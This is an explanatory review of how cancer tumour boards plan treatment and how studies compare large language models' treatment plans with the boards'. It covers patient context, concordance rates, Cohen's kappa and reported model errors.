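# Large language models as clinical decision support: patient context, physical examination and trade-offs between specialists

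## How cancer treatment is planned and what a language model is given

Doctors can treat most cancers in more than one way, and many patients need some combination of surgery, radiotherapy and drugs. Each treatment has its own specialists, so hospitals bring them together in a tumour board, a regular meeting that recommends treatment for individual patients. Since 2023, researchers have been giving the same kinds of case to large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write answers to written requests, and comparing their plans with the boards'. Specialists often rate the models' plans as good, but a plan that reads well can still be wrong for the patient. The doubts concern three alleged limits: the model lacks or ignores facts about the patient, it cannot examine anyone, and it handles cases badly when the specialties disagree.

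### Who sits on a tumour board

In Britain, a tumour board is called a multidisciplinary team meeting. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* (Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues, 2021) lists the six kinds of member it needs according to national guidelines: surgeon, oncologist, radiologist, histopathologist, specialist cancer nurse and coordinator. Under these guidelines, everyone but the coordinator should contribute to every patient's plan.

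The surgeon judges whether the tumour can be removed and whether the patient would withstand the operation. Oncologists are responsible for drug treatment and radiotherapy, which are separate specialties in many countries. The radiologist shows the scans and explains how far the cancer has spread. The histopathologist has examined the tissue under a microscope and identifies the type of cancer, often with the genetic changes that determine which drugs could work. The nurse has often talked with the patient the longest. The coordinator prepares the list and records what the board recommends.

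The membership of multidisciplinary team meetings varies by country and cancer. *Involvement of radiologists in oncologic multidisciplinary team meetings*, a report on an international survey, lists palliative care physicians among the usual core members. The lung cancer board in *The lung cancer pathway* had thoracic surgeons, medical oncologists, lung physicians, radiologists, pathologists and nuclear medicine specialists, but called in rehabilitation specialists and nutritionists only for particular patients. Rehabilitation specialists and nutritionists are the staff most likely to have noticed that a patient can no longer manage the stairs. A chair runs the meeting and, under Cancer Australia's *Role of the Chair*, should encourage every discipline to contribute, sum up, and negotiate when members disagree, without dominating the clinical decision.

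### From referral to decision

A referring clinician, usually someone who has seen the patient and ordered the scans and the biopsy, sends the case to the board. The board works from a written case summary that covers the patient's history, scan and pathology reports, stage and other illnesses. NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020) makes the referrer responsible for the accuracy of this information.

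The same guidance has a minimum data set for patients whose treatment is standard enough for the board to list them without discussion. It includes the diagnosis, the stage, the patient's general fitness, other illnesses, relevant genetic tests, suitability for clinical trials, the patient's preference "if known", and any special circumstances. A frailty assessment is an optional local addition. The patient's home life would fit only under special circumstances, and only if somebody had asked about it. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 staff across the UK, 44% of respondents named insufficient detail on referral forms as a frequent problem and 40% named missing pathology results.

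English hospitals routinely discuss every cancer patient at board meetings, often more than once. Five professional bodies objected to this in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Royal colleges call for reform of ‘inefficient’ cancer treatment decision-making* (2025) and asked for boards to discuss only the most complex cases. In the 2026 survey, a typical lung cancer meeting had 11 to 20 people discussing 21 to 40 patients in one to two hours. On the three boards that Soukup and colleagues filmed, for breast, bowel and gynaecological cancer, patients got an average of two and a half to three and a half minutes each.

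Those few minutes should follow a recognisable order. Someone presents the patient and states the question for the board. Members then review the scans and pathology, compare the options and catch each other's errors. They combine their opinions into one recommendation, which someone announces to the room. The recommendation is carried out later, outside the meeting.

The board only makes a recommendation. Under the NHS England guidance, the responsible clinician and the patient make the decision, and they may decide otherwise. In *On paper it was a surgical success* (Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues, 2026), a geriatrician interviewed in the Netherlands described a woman with a tumour on the inside of her lip. Her board recommended surgery followed by radiotherapy. The operation would have disfigured her and impaired her speech for a time, and she declined it, knowing she would probably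 die within six months.

Unlike most patients, she took part in the board's discussion herself. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* (Specchia, Frisicale and colleagues, 2020) compared five earlier reviews, only one of which mentioned a format in which members examine the patient as well as discuss the case. Most members of most boards are therefore planning for a person they have not met, much as a model does. But they can see the scans, and there is usually a colleague in the room who has met the patient and can answer questions.

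### What the model receives

Developers train a large language model on a very large amount of text until it can continue a text plausibly, then train it further to answer requests. Older medical software mostly followed rules written by experts, so a clinician could trace which rule had produced the advice. A clinician can't trace a language model's advice this way, although the model can write out reasons for its answer, and reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

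Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician decides. Under US law, such software does not count as a medical device if it meets the conditions listed in the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the regulator's current interpretation.

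In a typical study, a researcher pastes a case summary into the model with an instruction to recommend treatment, sometimes adding the text of a treatment guideline. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 such studies with 3,845 patient cases. Twenty-three used real patient records, five used invented cases, and three used mixed or previously published material. The models in the review worked mainly from text, although many current models also accept images, sound or video.

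Specialists do most of the image interpretation before the summary is written. A chest scan has hundreds of images, but the summary has only a sentence giving the size of the tumour and the lymph nodes that appear enlarged. The radiologist has found the tumour, measured it and decided which other shadows to ignore. This makes the model's task easier than the board's, because perception is a large part of the work. It also limits the plan, because the report may leave out details a surgeon wants to see, such as how close the tumour lies to a blood vessel. One pathologist in the radiologists' survey valued the meeting because there the report is "not just read and acted on blindly", but a model given only the report cannot ask a pathologist about it.

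### A constructed patient

The following patient is constructed, to give the terms and the three limits something to attach to. This is the case summary:

> Man, 78, retired, married. Adenocarcinoma of the right upper lobe of the lung, 4.5 cm, with cancer in one group of lymph nodes in the centre of the chest. No distant spread. Stage IIIA. Moderate chronic obstructive pulmonary disease; treated high blood pressure. ECOG performance status 1. For discussion of treatment.

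It omits that he has to stop for breath on the way from the car park to the clinic, that his wife has dementia and depends on him for meals, washing and medicines, and that the nearest radiotherapy centre is an hour and a half from their house.

Stage III means that the cancer has spread within the chest but not to distant organs, so cure is still possible. Treatment with *curative intent* aims to remove the cancer for good, while treatment with *palliative intent* aims to control symptoms and prolong life. The options for lung cancer in general are surgery, radiotherapy, drugs and combinations of them, and *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) lists borderline cases among the decisions best made by a team. This man's case is borderline, and a surgeon might operate after *neoadjuvant* treatment, which is drugs or radiotherapy given before surgery. If the tumour is not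 suitable for surgery, a common curative plan is chemotherapy together with radiotherapy every weekday for about six weeks, which would require some thirty return journeys.

His lung disease and high blood pressure are *comorbidities*, illnesses he has besides the cancer. *Performance status* is a clinician's rating of how well he manages daily life. On ECOG-ACRIN's *ECOG Performance Status Scale*, grade 0 is fully active and grade 5 is dead. At grade 1, a patient cannot do strenuous activities but can still do light work. At grade 2, he can look after himself and is on his feet for more than half the day, but can no longer work. Doctors are often willing to give a grade 1 patient combined treatment that they would hesitate to give at grade 2. A man who has given up everything that makes him breathless, without mentioning it, can be mistaken for a grade 1. *Frailty* is distinct from performance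 status. It is a reduced physical reserve that makes a patient more likely to be harmed by treatment, and the summary has no information about it.

Six weeks of combined treatment is a defensible plan based on the summary alone, but it should be reconsidered in light of the three missing facts. If the breathlessness comes from heart failure, the plan may be *overtreatment*, treatment whose likely harm to this patient outweighs its likely benefit. The plan may still be appropriate if he is breathless because he does not use his inhaler properly. His wife's needs and the journey might rule out thirty trips, or a social worker might arrange care and transport. Somebody has to settle these questions before choosing a plan, and the answers will not necessarily favour less treatment.

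### Missing context and unused context

Researchers who study medical decisions call facts such as the patient's wife and his journey "patient context". Modderkolk and colleagues use a model that divides patient context into twelve domains, two of which fit him: competing responsibilities and access to care. The standard definition covers only what lies "outside of the boundaries" of the patient's skin, so it would exclude his breathlessness. The distinction hardly matters for a language model that works from text, because a summary can leave out either kind of fact.

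How a fact fails to reach the plan matters much more. A fact that should change the plan is *missing context* if it is not in the text the model was given, and *unused context* if it is in the text but the model fails to weigh it. Better notes would fix only missing context. If nobody wrote down that the man's wife depends on him, the fault lies first with the summary, and a board that didn't know him would make the same mistake. If the summary describes her dementia in a full sentence and the model still proposes thirty trips without comment, the fault is the model's.

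Studies do not always separate missing context from poor judgement. Konzmann and colleagues report that models disagreed with boards partly because they failed to account for frailty or limited local resources, but the human team knew these facts and the prompt did not contain them. Such disagreements are weak evidence about a model's judgement. Missing context does count against a model when the model fails to flag the gap. The same review found models recommending breast cancer treatment without flagging that the case description left out whether the patient had been through the menopause, which a good clinician would have asked about.

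Doctors sometimes miss relevant facts about a patient's circumstances, and sometimes hear them but don't use them. In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010) sent actors posing as patients to practising physicians. The physicians produced error-free plans in 73% of straightforward visits, but in only 22% of those in which the patient's circumstances should have changed the plan. The test was deliberately hard, so these figures do not give the error rate of ordinary practice. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2013) had real patients carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 trainee doctors. The recorded cases contained 548 warning signs, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, and the doctors asked about 32% of them. Some signs were false alarms, but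 if the doctor did not ask and the patient did not volunteer an explanation, any relevant fact stayed missing. The explanation came out in 208 cases, and the doctors adapted the plan in 59% of these, leaving the fact unused in the rest. Problems improved in 71% of cases with an adapted plan and 46% of those without one, although an observational study cannot prove that the adaptation was the cause.

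### Three claims and the studies that test them

With the constructed patient in hand, the alleged limits become separate claims, each of which could be true or false without the others.

1. **Context.** The model plans without facts that should change the plan. To test for unused context, a researcher puts the dependent wife into the summary and checks whether the plan changes. To test for missing context, the researcher leaves her out and checks whether the model asks who is at home.
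2. **Examination.** Some facts exist only once somebody has watched, listened to or touched the patient, and the model cannot obtain them. Here the test is how often an examination changes a plan that the written record supported, and whether video, sound or measuring devices could supply the same finding. Once a clinician writes "stops for breath after fifty metres" in the notes, it is ordinary text, and any failure to weigh it belongs under context.
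3. **Trade-offs.** Even with every fact in front of it, the model weighs the specialties' competing aims badly. The surgeon may see a removable tumour where the oncologist sees lungs that will not tolerate what comes next. The test needs cases of real conflict, with the same full information for model and board.

The most common kind of study compares the model's plan with a tumour board's recommendation, as 29 of the 31 studies in the Konzmann review did. These studies report a concordance rate, the share of cases in which the two match. A mismatch does not show which plan was better, and it may mean only that the board had more information. Other researchers have specialists grade the plans, ideally without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, which is called blinded grading. This method does not assume that the board was right, but raters who see only the summary will not notice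 that it leaves out the wife either.

Experiments that add a single fact to a case or remove one can show whether a model uses that fact, but the cases are artificial. Research on physical examination mostly concerns doctors, so it applies to models only indirectly, by showing how much information a model could miss without an examination. For trade-offs between specialists, researchers have built multi-agent systems, in which copies of one or more models take roles such as surgeon and radiologist and exchange messages. Studies that compare clinicians working with and without a model are the closest to practice. They can show whether decisions improve, and whether the clinician who has met the patient corrects a bad plan or goes along with it, a tendency known as automation bias.

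## How well tumour boards themselves perform

Measuring concordance means taking the tumour board's plan as the right answer. Researchers have also studied how well the boards perform, almost always in observational studies. There is plenty of evidence, but most of it is weak.

### Changes of plan

Boards often change the plan a patient's own doctor had in mind. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* includes five reviews, which cover 120 studies. In the review of digestive cancers, boards altered 23% to 42% of treatment plans and 18% to 27% of diagnoses. In the reviews of other cancers, the share of altered plans varied too widely to give a typical figure, from 2% to 52%. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes, treatment concordance* (Brülhart, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) found eight breast cancer studies that compared the plan before and after the meeting.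 Seven reported changes in 41% to 67% of cases, and the eighth in only 5%. Most of the changes were towards gentler treatment, such as a smaller operation.

Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, describe a study in which the board changed treatment in 72% of cases, mainly after radiologists had re-read the images. In another study, the board changed a quarter of plans, mostly to request more tests. In a third, boards changed more plans when the presenting doctor had less than 15 years' experience, so boards probably catch some mistakes.

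A changed plan is not always a better one. In the review of digestive cancers, 98% of plans followed national guidelines with a board and 83% without, which is partial evidence that boards improve plans. But the umbrella review rated all five of its reviews "critically low", the lowest quality rating, partly because they had no protocol written in advance and no set method for judging bias.

### Survival

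The best-known evidence that boards save lives comes from Glasgow. In October 1995 the city's health authority set up boards for all breast cancer patients, while neighbouring authorities in the west of Scotland did not. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) compared 13,722 women from the two areas. After the change, five-year survival from breast cancer rose from 71.3% to 79.2% in Glasgow and from 73.6% to 75.9% elsewhere. Adjusted for age, deprivation and year of diagnosis, Glasgow's death rate from the disease was 11% higher than its neighbours' before the change and 18% lower afterwards.

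Survival also rose in the neighbouring areas, which had no boards. Treatment and detection improve over time, and in a before-and-after study all of that improvement looks like an effect of the board. One British study in the Brülhart review reported that five-year survival among women aged 70 and over rose from 56% to 71% after boards began. It had no comparison area, so it can't show how much of the rise would have happened without them.

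Glasgow's comparison area controls for general progress, but it cannot separate the effect of the meetings from that of the other reforms. Glasgow also put each team under a specialist surgeon who did more than 50 breast cancer operations a year, issued guidelines written by the surgeon whose patients survived longest, audited results, and stopped doctors who operated on few patients from treating breast cancer. Before the reform, five-year survival at the worst Glasgow hospital was 36.7%. Afterwards, it was between 78.5% and 80.2% at all five remaining hospitals. Moving patients away from such a hospital would raise average survival even without meetings.

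Other researchers compare patients whom a board discussed with patients whom it did not, but the choice of which patients to discuss skews the comparison. Engborg, Hedberg and colleagues (2026), in *Association of multidisciplinary team meetings and survival in gastric cancer patients*, followed 7,813 Swedes with stomach cancer. Median survival was 12.0 months with a board's recommendation and 5.9 months without. But the odds of being discussed were less than a third as high for patients in their eighties as for patients under 50, and about a fifth as high for patients at ECOG grade 4 as for those at grade 0. After the researchers adjusted for age, performance status, stage, year and recommended treatment, the death rate was only 11% lower with a board's recommendation.

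Even that figure may be too high. Patients have to live long enough to reach the meeting, so the earliest deaths all fall in the group whose cases were never discussed. When Engborg and colleagues excluded everyone who died within 17 days of diagnosis, the usual wait for a meeting, the advantage shrank to 8%. Their register also held little information on comorbidity, and doctors may not have referred patients who were visibly failing.

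Careful staging can also produce an apparent benefit. Suppose a board orders an extra scan that finds a small distant metastasis, moving a patient from stage II to stage IV. The stage II group loses someone who was going to do badly, and the stage IV group gains someone healthier than most of its members. Survival improves in both groups although nobody has lived longer. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. In the Swedish register, the stage was missing for 29% of patients without a board's recommendation and 10% of patients with one, so doctors had not staged the two groups equally well.

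Ten of the eleven breast cancer studies in the Brülhart review that looked at survival or recurrence favour boards. But five of those ten compared patients whose treatment followed the board's recommendation with patients whose treatment did not. People who depart from a recommendation are often older or have other illnesses, and would probably have died sooner whatever the board had recommended. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* (Di Pilla, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) pooled three studies and found a 14% lower risk of death, but pooling does not remove any bias the studies share. The printed confidence interval, 0.81 to 0.97, is also not centred on the estimate of 0.86, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

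The least favourable result for tumour boards comes from a comparison between hospitals. Keating, Landrum and Lamont (2012) asked 138 US veterans' hospitals whether they had a tumour board, then checked 27 measures of treatment and survival. Seven measures differed between hospitals with and without boards, and hospitals with boards did worse on some of them. Chance alone should produce one or two differences in 27 comparisons, and only one difference remained after correction for multiple comparisons. The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care* reports that one-year survival in the most common type of lung cancer was 41.3% in hospitals with no board, 39.5% with a general board and 41.0% with a lung cancer board.

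The one difference that remained significant after correction was in how often patients with small cell lung cancer that had not spread widely received both chemotherapy and radiotherapy. About 62% received both in hospitals with a tumour board, against 28% in hospitals without one. For stage IIIA lung cancer treated without surgery, which could be the constructed patient's situation, the difference was in the same direction but was not significant after correction. Both treatments need two specialties to cooperate, so one would expect a meeting to help.

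Keating and colleagues suggested that they found so little either because boards had no effect or because the effect may depend on how well a board works, which they could not detect by recording only whether a board was present. *The Improved Effects of a Multidisciplinary Team on the Survival* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) supports the second explanation. It used the records of 16,354 breast cancer patients at a Shanghai hospital and matched those whose cases went to a board with similar patients whose cases did not. According to Brülhart and colleagues, patients benefited only after the hospital had reorganised its board, with a coordinator, a pathologist always present, fewer cases per meeting and 20 to 30 minutes for each patient instead of 5 to 10. This study is also observational. The most likely explanation for all these results is that organised specialist care prolongs lives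 and that the meeting contributes some unknown part of the benefit.

### Inside the meeting

Tumour boards usually have only a few minutes for each patient. Research for Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services* included observation of 624 discussions across the UK. On average, these lasted two minutes and involved three members, according to Purushotham (2017) in *Multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care need to change*. For *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, observers attended ten weekly meetings of about three hours each. The average discussion took 3 minutes 20 seconds and the shortest 31 seconds. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* reports discussions of about five minutes.

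Half a minute may be enough for a routine case, but it is too little when information is missing. The board can then postpone the decision. In the Danish meetings, 23% of cases ended without a treatment decision, partly because some patients needed more tests first. Postponing is often right, but a model gets no credit for it in a study that counts only matching treatments.

The people who know the patient are often absent or quiet. In *Patients' Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making*, a French study of 290 discussions, the physician in charge of the patient was absent from 112. Of the 33 breast cancer studies in the Brülhart review that listed the board's members, 19 listed specialist nurses and none listed a geriatrician.

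Rosell, Melander and colleagues (2022) note in *Registered nurses' views on consideration of patient perspectives during multidisciplinary team meetings* that boards expect nurses to convey the patient's perspective. However, nurses seldom speak. In a study that Schweiger and colleagues describe, surgeons took 47% of the speaking time, while specialist nurses and coordinators had between 1% and 4%. There were also about twice as many interruptions and unfinished sentences in the second half of the meeting. Nurses may matter more than their speaking time suggests. In *Breast cancer teams*, Haward, Amir and colleagues (2003) studied 72 English teams and found that those with a higher proportion of breast care nurses did better overall.

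Much patient context never comes up in tumour board discussions. In one study in the Schweiger review, members mentioned comorbidities in only half of the cases and non-medical information in fewer than a tenth. Another found that boards presented comorbidities well but patients' views and social circumstances poorly. In the French study, members raised non-medical facts in a third of discussions. A German study found that missing information about a patient's circumstances or wishes made no clear difference to the final decision. Perhaps those facts would not have mattered, or perhaps the boards had got used to deciding without them.

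In a study of older women with breast cancer, a tumour board planned treatment, then met again after the women had completed a geriatric assessment (a structured check of things like daily functioning, medicines and social support). The board changed treatment in 22% of cases, mostly by leaving out radiotherapy. Its first plans had lacked patient context, as a model's can. Boards can also fail to use the context they have. In another study in the Brülhart review, the assessment came before the meeting, but the board still did not recommend chemotherapy for 5 of 36 women whom the assessment had classed as fit and for whom the guidelines advised it.

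### Recommendations that patients and doctors do not follow

The share of recommendations carried out after the meeting is a rough measure of how well the plans suited the patients. Schweiger and colleagues report that hospitals carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. For breast cancer, the range in the Brülhart review is 17% to 93%, although 13 of its 17 studies were above 80%.

Most departures from a board's recommendations stem from the patient's health or preferences. In the review of digestive cancers in *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, comorbidity accounted for 45% of the recommendations that doctors did not follow and patient preference for 35%. New clinical information explained 10%, and disagreement by the treating physician only 5%. In the breast cancer studies, patient preference was the most common reason, appearing in 12 of 17 studies, while comorbidities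 appeared in 6. Preference was also the most common reason in the newest studies in the Schweiger review, from 2025.

These two reasons have different implications for the board's performance. A comorbidity usually exists before the meeting, so if it stops the treatment a week later, either nobody mentioned it or the board underestimated it. Many patients, however, can form a preference only when somebody explains what the treatment involves, and a refusal at that point means the system is working as it should. The Dutch woman who declined surgery on her lip was using the board's advice, and her refusal does not prove the advice was bad. A refusal is the board's failure if the patient had already told the nurse what she wanted.

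Eight of the breast cancer studies found a similar pattern with age, with older patients less likely to receive what the board had recommended. One study found the opposite, but its board had adapted its advice more to age, recommending chemotherapy to 28% of women aged 65 or over and 64% of women under 50. More of the older women may have followed the advice because it was less demanding. Their following it does not show that it was right, because boards can undertreat fit older people and none of the studies measured quality of life.

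Some apparent departures from boards' recommendations are only gaps in the records. In one study in the Schweiger review, 59% of the recommendations that seemed not to have been followed involved missing documentation. The reasons for real departures still matter when testing a model. The main ones are comorbidity and patient choice, which are also the context that critics say models miss. A researcher who compares a model's answer with the board's recommendation, instead of with the treatment the patient eventually had, counts some plans that were not followed as correct answers.

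### Whether another board would agree

The obvious way to measure the reliability of tumour boards is to give several of them the same case files and compare their plans, but neither of the two large 2026 reviews describes a study that did this. Their evidence is indirect. A 2023 study in the Schweiger review found that, in ovarian cancer, centres with many cases and little time for discussion had less input from surgeons and operated on fewer patients. Each centre had different patients, though, so some of the variation may have been justified.

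Second-opinion boards come closer, because they reconsider patients who already have a plan. Three of the breast cancer studies in the Brülhart review looked at such boards, and all three found changes in at least 41% of cases. This overstates the disagreement between boards, since the first plan may have come from a single doctor and people who seek a second opinion often have difficult cases. Comparing the plans with guidelines does not show which was right either. Boards' recommendations agreed with guidelines in 69% to 98% of breast cancer cases. They agreed less often for older patients, for whom the guidelines rest on trials in younger and fitter people.

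Some disagreement between competent boards is therefore likely, which limits how well a concordance rate can measure a model's quality. Suppose two equally good boards would choose the same treatment for 80 patients out of 100. A model that made the same choices as the second board would score 80% against the first, and a reader could mistake the other 20 cases for errors. A model that scored 90% would agree with the first board more often than the second board does, but that would not make its choices better than the second board's.

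The ceiling probably differs from case to case. Where boards discuss every patient, as in England, many cases are routine and almost any competent planner would give the same answer. Boards are more likely to split over someone like the constructed patient, whose lungs, home life and distance from the hospital all bear on the choice. Concordance can therefore be high in a mostly routine sample even if agreement on the difficult cases is poor. Interpreting a model's score requires a second board's score on the same patients, with the difficult cases counted separately.

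## Studies that compare the model's plan with the tumour board's

In most concordance studies, researchers give a model the case summaries of patients whom a tumour board has already discussed, leave out the board's decisions and count how often the model's plan matches the board's. The resulting percentage depends on the model, but also on which patients the researchers include, which answers they allow and what they accept as a match.

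### From an old case to a percentage

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 of the 113 cases that a South Korean hospital's board for pancreatic and bile duct cancers discussed in one year. The researchers rearranged the documents that doctors had prepared before each meeting into a standard summary with the patient's age and sex, scan reports, biopsy results and blood tests. They pasted each summary into four models and told them to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance (monitoring without treatment) or further tests. They then compared each answer with the decision in the board's records.

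Studies that compare plans must define what counts as the same plan. Jo and colleagues classed every plan by its first step, so they counted a mismatch if the board's plan was immediate surgery and the model's was chemotherapy followed by surgery, although both aimed to remove the tumour. They also put chemotherapy to shrink a tumour before surgery in the same category as chemotherapy to prolong life, so a match could hide a disagreement about whether to attempt a cure.

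The results also depend on which patients are included. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, analysed only the 125 of their hospital's 269 pancreatic cancer cases that had complete records, and could not say why the other 144 had dropped out. Patients with incomplete records may well be the harder cases. Researchers must also remove clues to the board's plan from the model's input. Mergen, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted tumor board decision-making in pancreatic oncology*, deleted phrases about treatment that doctors had already scheduled.

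Some researchers run the model in parallel with the board instead of using old cases. Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, gave GPT-4o the cases of 100 patients while a Turkish hospital's board was discussing them. A doctor who had not attended the meetings compiled the case summaries, and the board never saw the model's answers. This timing removes one source of unfairness, since a model given old cases may draw on more recent medicine than the board could. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, for example, tested models from 2026 on cases from 2022 and 2023.

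The one summary that Dogan and colleagues printed describes a 65-year-old man with difficulty swallowing, an ECOG performance status of 1, no comorbidities and a tumour where the gullet meets the stomach. One scan suggested that the cancer might have spread within the abdomen, but nobody had confirmed this. The summary gives the exact levels of two tumour markers in his blood but includes nothing about his home or his wishes.

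### Agreement by chance

In Jo and colleagues' study, the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, surgery for 25 and something else for 5. A rule that always answered "chemotherapy" would agree with the board in 77 cases (72%), but would deny surgery to all 25 patients the board chose it for. On the first attempt, GPT-4o matched the board in 78 cases, one more than the rule, while GPT-5.2 matched it in 73, Gemini 3 Pro in 72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 52.

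Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed share of matches. C is the share expected if the model assigned treatments at random, using each as often as it actually did. For each treatment, one multiplies the board's share by the model's share, and C is the sum of these products. The rule uses only one treatment, so C = 0.72 × 1 = 0.72. P is also 0.72, so κ = (0.72 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

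GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.43, although it matched the board's plan in only one more case than the rule did. Its answers were more varied, so only about 52% of cases would have matched by chance. The model correctly identified some of the surgical patients but made errors among the chemotherapy patients. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are conventions with no clinical meaning.

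Two results can also rank differently by kappa than by percentage agreement. In Palzer and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 agreed with the board on 66% of patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. GPT-4o agreed on 73% in the Korean study, but GPT-5.4's kappa was higher, at 0.60, because the liver board had assigned its patients to nine kinds of treatment, which made matches by chance less likely.

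Some papers confuse percentage agreement with kappa. Dogan and colleagues report a "concordance rate of 76.4%" and discuss the other 23.6%, but 0.764 is their kappa. Their table shows 84 matches in 100 patients. Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, list plain proportions as kappa values, so 8 matches out of 10 appear as a kappa of 0.80. They argue that chance agreement is negligible when there are many possible treatments, but this holds only if no treatment is much more common than the rest.

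A model can make serious errors that a correctly calculated kappa doesn't reveal. Mergen and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, on 42 patients with newly diagnosed pancreatic cancer. The board had chosen immediate surgery for 12, neoadjuvant treatment for 7 and palliative treatment for 23. With two of the four prompts, the model matched the board's choice for 33 patients (78.6%), and the published figures give a kappa of about 0.6 for both. With either prompt, the model failed to identify any of the seven neoadjuvant patients. It classed most of them as palliative, which would have denied them the chance that drugs might make their tumours removable.

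With worked examples in the prompt, the model found all three neoadjuvant patients remaining in the test set, but it also put 12 other patients in that group, and overall agreement fell to 57%. Readers can see such failures only if researchers report agreement separately for each treatment.

### Two reviews and the early models

The two systematic reviews of 2026 mostly cover the same early period of research. *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Prabhakaran, Bell and colleagues, 2026) included 34 publications with 3,513 patients and excluded invented cases. Concordance ranged from 16% to 100% and was highest in prostate cancer when researchers had told the model to follow international guidelines. A third of the studies had a high risk of bias. The problems the reviewers listed included overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening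 recommendations.

A range of 16% to 100% reveals little about what any particular model can do. Konzmann and colleagues found almost as wide a range within breast cancer alone, from 16% to 94%. They also examined how carefully researchers had done the 31 studies in their review:

- In 8 studies, the assessors did not know whether a recommendation came from the model or the board. In 14, they did know.
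- In 4 studies, the researchers separated serious disagreements from minor ones. In the others, a slightly different dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment.
- In 9 studies, the researchers asked the model the same question more than once.
- In 3 studies, they fully reported the settings that control how much a model's answers vary.

Fewer than half of the studies used patients of representative complexity, and agreement was higher where researchers had selected simpler cases. Konzmann and colleagues therefore suspect that the published rates overstate how often models' plans would match those of boards in ordinary practice.

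More than half of the model tests in their review involved OpenAI's GPT family, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1. The results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now of historical interest. Aghamaliyev, Karimbayli and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango*, tested GPT-3.5 on 115 cases of digestive cancer. In 19% of them, the model offered only general information about the disease. Liao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and reproducibility of ChatGPT responses*, found that GPT-4 agreed entirely with a panel of breast cancer experts in 46% of 362 cases.

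When GPT-3.5 did give a specific answer, it matched the board's overall strategy in 83% of cases but the exact treatment in only 65%. Both figures come from the same answers and differ only in how a match was defined, which still matters when reading newer studies.

### Results from newer models

Krollmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, on 30 German patients who had already had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. They gave it the relevant guidelines, ran each case three times and took the majority answer. They mainly compared its plans with a surgical oncologist's reading of the German guidelines rather than with the board's plans. The model's plans and the board's each fully matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases.

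The model and the board each followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases, but not always in the same ones. Both followed them in 17 cases, only the model did in 4, only the board did in 4, and neither did in 5. Krollmann and colleagues think that the model and the board tended to depart from the guidelines in the same difficult cases. But the overlap is only slightly larger than chance would produce, since both would have followed the guidelines in about 15 cases if their choices had been unrelated.

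*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of a single cancer, with 300 patients in Turkey. Gemini 2.5, with a full set of American guidelines in its prompt, chose the same category of treatment as the board in 85% of cases (kappa 0.79). MedGemma, a smaller model that Google trained on medical material, did so in 70% to 74% of cases. Only Gemini had the guidelines, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model itself.

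Gemini matched only 3 of the board's 9 decisions for surgery or a similar procedure, and recommended palliative chemotherapy for the other 6 patients. MedGemma's typical error was to recommend chemotherapy for patients whom the board wanted only to monitor. At its standard setting, it did this for 49 of 84 such patients. Two senior board members rated 7 of Gemini's 300 recommendations as harmful, compared with 37 of MedGemma's.

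In Palzer and colleagues' study of 100 patients with liver and bile duct cancers, agreement with the tumour board differed widely between models. GPT-5.4 agreed with the board in 80% of the bile duct cancer cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56%. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the figures were 66% and 38%. The researchers entered all cases in the same chat, so earlier patients could have influenced the answers about later ones.

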